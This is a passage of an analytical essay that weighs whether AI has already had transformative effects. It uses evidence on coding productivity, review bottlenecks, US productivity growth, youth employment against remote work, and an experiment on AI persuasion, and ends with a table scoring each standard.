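Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms, and since 2023 it has asked whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they did, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Even a large rise in this share would be weak evidence about AI's effects, because a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

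Programmers adopted AI much faster than most other workers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Output had risen by only an estimated 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. All of that gain was among experienced programmers, although beginners used AI more.

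Spending on AI is an even poorer guide to its effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for one of these tools rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of code changes per developer rose 1.7-fold.

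### From code to finished software

The company is still one of the best places to look for an effect, because in June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He set the target in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They regard the results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because this one was so favourable to AI.

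The average number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was significant at the 5% level. These averages include the early months of use, when gains were smallest, so they probably understate the later effect.

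The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would not reveal code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

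More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared AI users with similar developers and estimated that autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes, or "commits", by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the estimated total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage between writing code and shipping it, according to the paper and an MIT Sloan summary.

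| Stage | Change associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Commits | Up to 180% more |
| Software projects | 50% more |
| Software releases | 30% more |
| New apps in four large app marketplaces | A moderate increase |
| Total use of apps in those marketplaces | No increase |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below one means that each is of little use without the other. A standard formula makes the consequence clearer. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, output is

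*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling *A* while people work no harder raises output by 21%. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26%, and no further increase in *A* could add even another tenth of a percentage point. The equal weights are only an assumption, but the example shows how a huge rise in coding could lead to a small rise in releases. It is a measured case of the bottlenecks that Ben Jones expects in research.

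The flat figure for app use matters most for the effects condition, because software changes people's lives only if they use it. But the figure doesn't include programs that never appear in an app marketplace, such as those a hospital or bank writes for its own staff.

### Profits and national productivity

If AI were transforming business, some of the change should eventually appear in company accounts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI.

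However, a real gain may not show up in profits. If every firm in a market cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers. The gain would then appear in national productivity figures instead.

US productivity growth has improved. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.2% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which relays the official release. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that it has grown by 2.7% a year since the beginning of 2023, about 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2007 to 2019.

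AI can hardly have started this improvement. Growth picked up within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only 3.7% of firms were using AI the following September. If those firms were of average size, each would have needed to raise its output per hour by about a third to add 1.2 points to national growth. AI could have contributed more by 2025, but economists' ten-year estimates differ widely. Daron Acemoglu's ceiling of 0.66% comes to less than 0.07 points a year, a small fraction of the extra growth. The estimate of 15% comes to 1.4 points a year, more than all of the extra growth. Both are forecasts, so neither measures what AI did between 2023 and 2025.

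A single quarter of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI has had a large effect. Batten first reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised the quarterly figure to 5.2% because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked. Its estimate of output was unchanged, so the revision did not reflect new evidence about technology.

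### Young workers

Baum's example of a large effect was job loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for job losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up, then tracked employment in each group after ChatGPT's release.

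They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

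Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small relative to the labour market. The exposed occupations accounted for 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the difference of 21 percentage points amounts to about 12% of the group's jobs. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is below 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. That is serious for people who can't find a first job, but far smaller than the wide-scale job loss that Baum had in mind.

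AI may not have caused all of the fall in early-career hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work is a more likely cause. Managers find it harder to supervise people at home, and beginners learn more slowly away from their colleagues, so firms have less reason to hire beginners. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

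Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. When they modelled AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they modelled both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

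A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true effects are *a* for AI and *w* for remote work, and the correlation between the two is *r*. A study that leaves out remote work will then estimate the effect of AI as

*a* + *rw*

If *a* = 0, *w* = −5 points and *r* = 0.77, AI appears to reduce the junior share by almost four points even though it has no effect. Likewise, a study that left out AI could exaggerate the effect of remote work.

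The timing also gives some support to the remote-work explanation. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis linked the rise in graduate unemployment to remote jobs and found that AI did not explain it, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

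Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 18 percentage points, and about 15 after they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They agree that exposed occupations began to lose ground before ChatGPT, but attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. These occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

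Two other results weaken the case that AI caused the gap. First, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap from 18 points to 9. This may mean that young graduates had other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at the knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The second result is harder to explain away. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in a national government survey, which was not clearly different from zero.

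The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives another argument against AI as the main cause. Unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, which is evidence of a generally weak labour market. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between more and less exposed occupations even where few workers have degrees, so a weak labour market and AI could both be having an effect.

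AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring. The losses were greatest where people used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mainly used it as an aid. Remote work would not obviously produce that difference. The size of AI's effect is much less certain. The European Central Bank, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes on youth unemployment, also thinks there is not yet enough evidence to blame either AI or remote work specifically.

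### Persuasion

Researchers have measured at least one non-economic effect of AI, persuasion, with unusual care. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted about a non-political topic.

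| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were.

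In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Participants were giving up real money, so their donations are better evidence of an effect on behaviour than answers on a rating scale.

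Most of the effect faded, however. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

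The study is evidence of a capability, and of what might happen if people used it widely. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would give a campaign. If a campaign held such conversations with 5% of an electorate, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.6 points immediately and less than 0.1 points some months later. The immediate shift could conceivably matter in a very close election, though a point on an attitude scale is not a percentage point of the vote, and the other side could use AI too. To establish social change, someone would have to show that AI had changed the result of an actual election or the total amount that people give to charity.

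### Electricity and the productivity paradox

People who expect more from AI can reply that the largest effects of a new technology often come late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This mismatch between impressive technology and weak growth is called the *productivity paradox*.

The economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 with the example of electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early users replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which determined where every machine had to stand. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey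 factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Productivity in manufacturing rose quickly in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

Computers followed a similar path. He and colleagues note that the large investments in information technology between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

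This reply can excuse any absence of effect. Someone who said in 1882 that electricity needed time would have been right, but people could say the same of a technology that never has large effects. The delay explanation deserves credit only if it predicts something we would not expect from a technology with small effects.

It does lead to some predictions of this kind. Gains should grow as people learn to use the technology. In the software company, AI multiplied a developer's output by an estimated 1.51 three months after the developer started using it, 1.55 after six months and 1.99 after nine. Gains should also be larger where old arrangements do not hinder the technology's use. Developers there produced 44% more with AI in collections of code created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This resembles the difference between new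 and old factories. Neither result is conclusive, because the AI models improved over the same months and the newer code used more modern technology.

Defenders of the delay explanation should also say what evidence would count against it. The comparison with electricity will look much weaker if, after firms have had several more years to reorganise, a large rise in coding still leads to only a small rise in finished software.

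The effects condition in Baum's definition is about AI that *has* large and transformative effects. If AI's largest effects are still to come, the delay explanation defends a forecast but does not help to show that AI has already met the condition.

AI could also have already had effects that official figures don't show. The productivity J-curve implies that these figures miss some of what firms create while they reorganise. But the missing output would have to be enormous for growth to have reached the thresholds. In the earlier example, the lower threshold for total factor productivity required output per worker to grow by 4.5% a year. If true growth had been 4.5% instead of the measured 2.7%, statisticians would have missed about $540 billion of output in the first year in a $30 trillion economy, and about $1.7 trillion a year by the third. Some mismeasurement is likely, but a gap of that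 size would need strong evidence.

### The thresholds applied

The table applies each standard to *actual* effects. For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level, it also includes the stricter version that requires a minimum size of effect.

| Standard | May 2020 | Late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative, no minimum size | Undecided | Met | AI has changed how most programmers work |
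| Narrowly transformative, with a large effect | Undecided | Undecided | AI's part in surveillance is unclear, and far more code has led to few more releases |
| Transformative, like electricity | Not met | Not met | No pervasive rise in productivity that anyone can trace to AI |
| Radically transformative, like the industrial revolution | Not met | Not met | No radical change in measures of human progress |
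| Karnofsky's short definition | Not met | Not met | No transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Dafoe's radical change in welfare, wealth or power | Undecided | Undecided | AI may have greatly strengthened some governments |
| Wide-scale loss of jobs | Not met | Not met | Losses appear mainly among young workers in exposed jobs |
| Total factor productivity growth at three to five times its average | Not met | Not met | Even output per hour has grown too slowly |
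| World growth of 10% a year (Nadella) | Not met | Not met | The world economy grows by about 3% a year |
| Growth of 30% a year | Not met | Not met | US output per hour would take about 26 years to double at its recent rate |

The verdict of "met" depends on whether the change in programming is practically irreversible. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. A company that stopped using the tools while its competitors kept them would risk falling behind, and nobody could recall the capable models that people have already downloaded. The case for irreversibility is stronger here than for the recommender systems of 2020, which a few large companies could have changed. But programmers have worked this way for only a few years, so a critic could reasonably call this verdict undecided too.

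The condition is easier to meet if *potential* effects count, as they do for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. AI surveillance had then probably met their lowest level by 2020, even if effects must reach a minimum size. The persuasion experiments add another candidate for 2026, but a weaker one than surveillance because the effects faded. Whether AI has met the growth thresholds would become an open question, because economists disagree about how much today's AI could raise productivity if every firm had reorganised around it.
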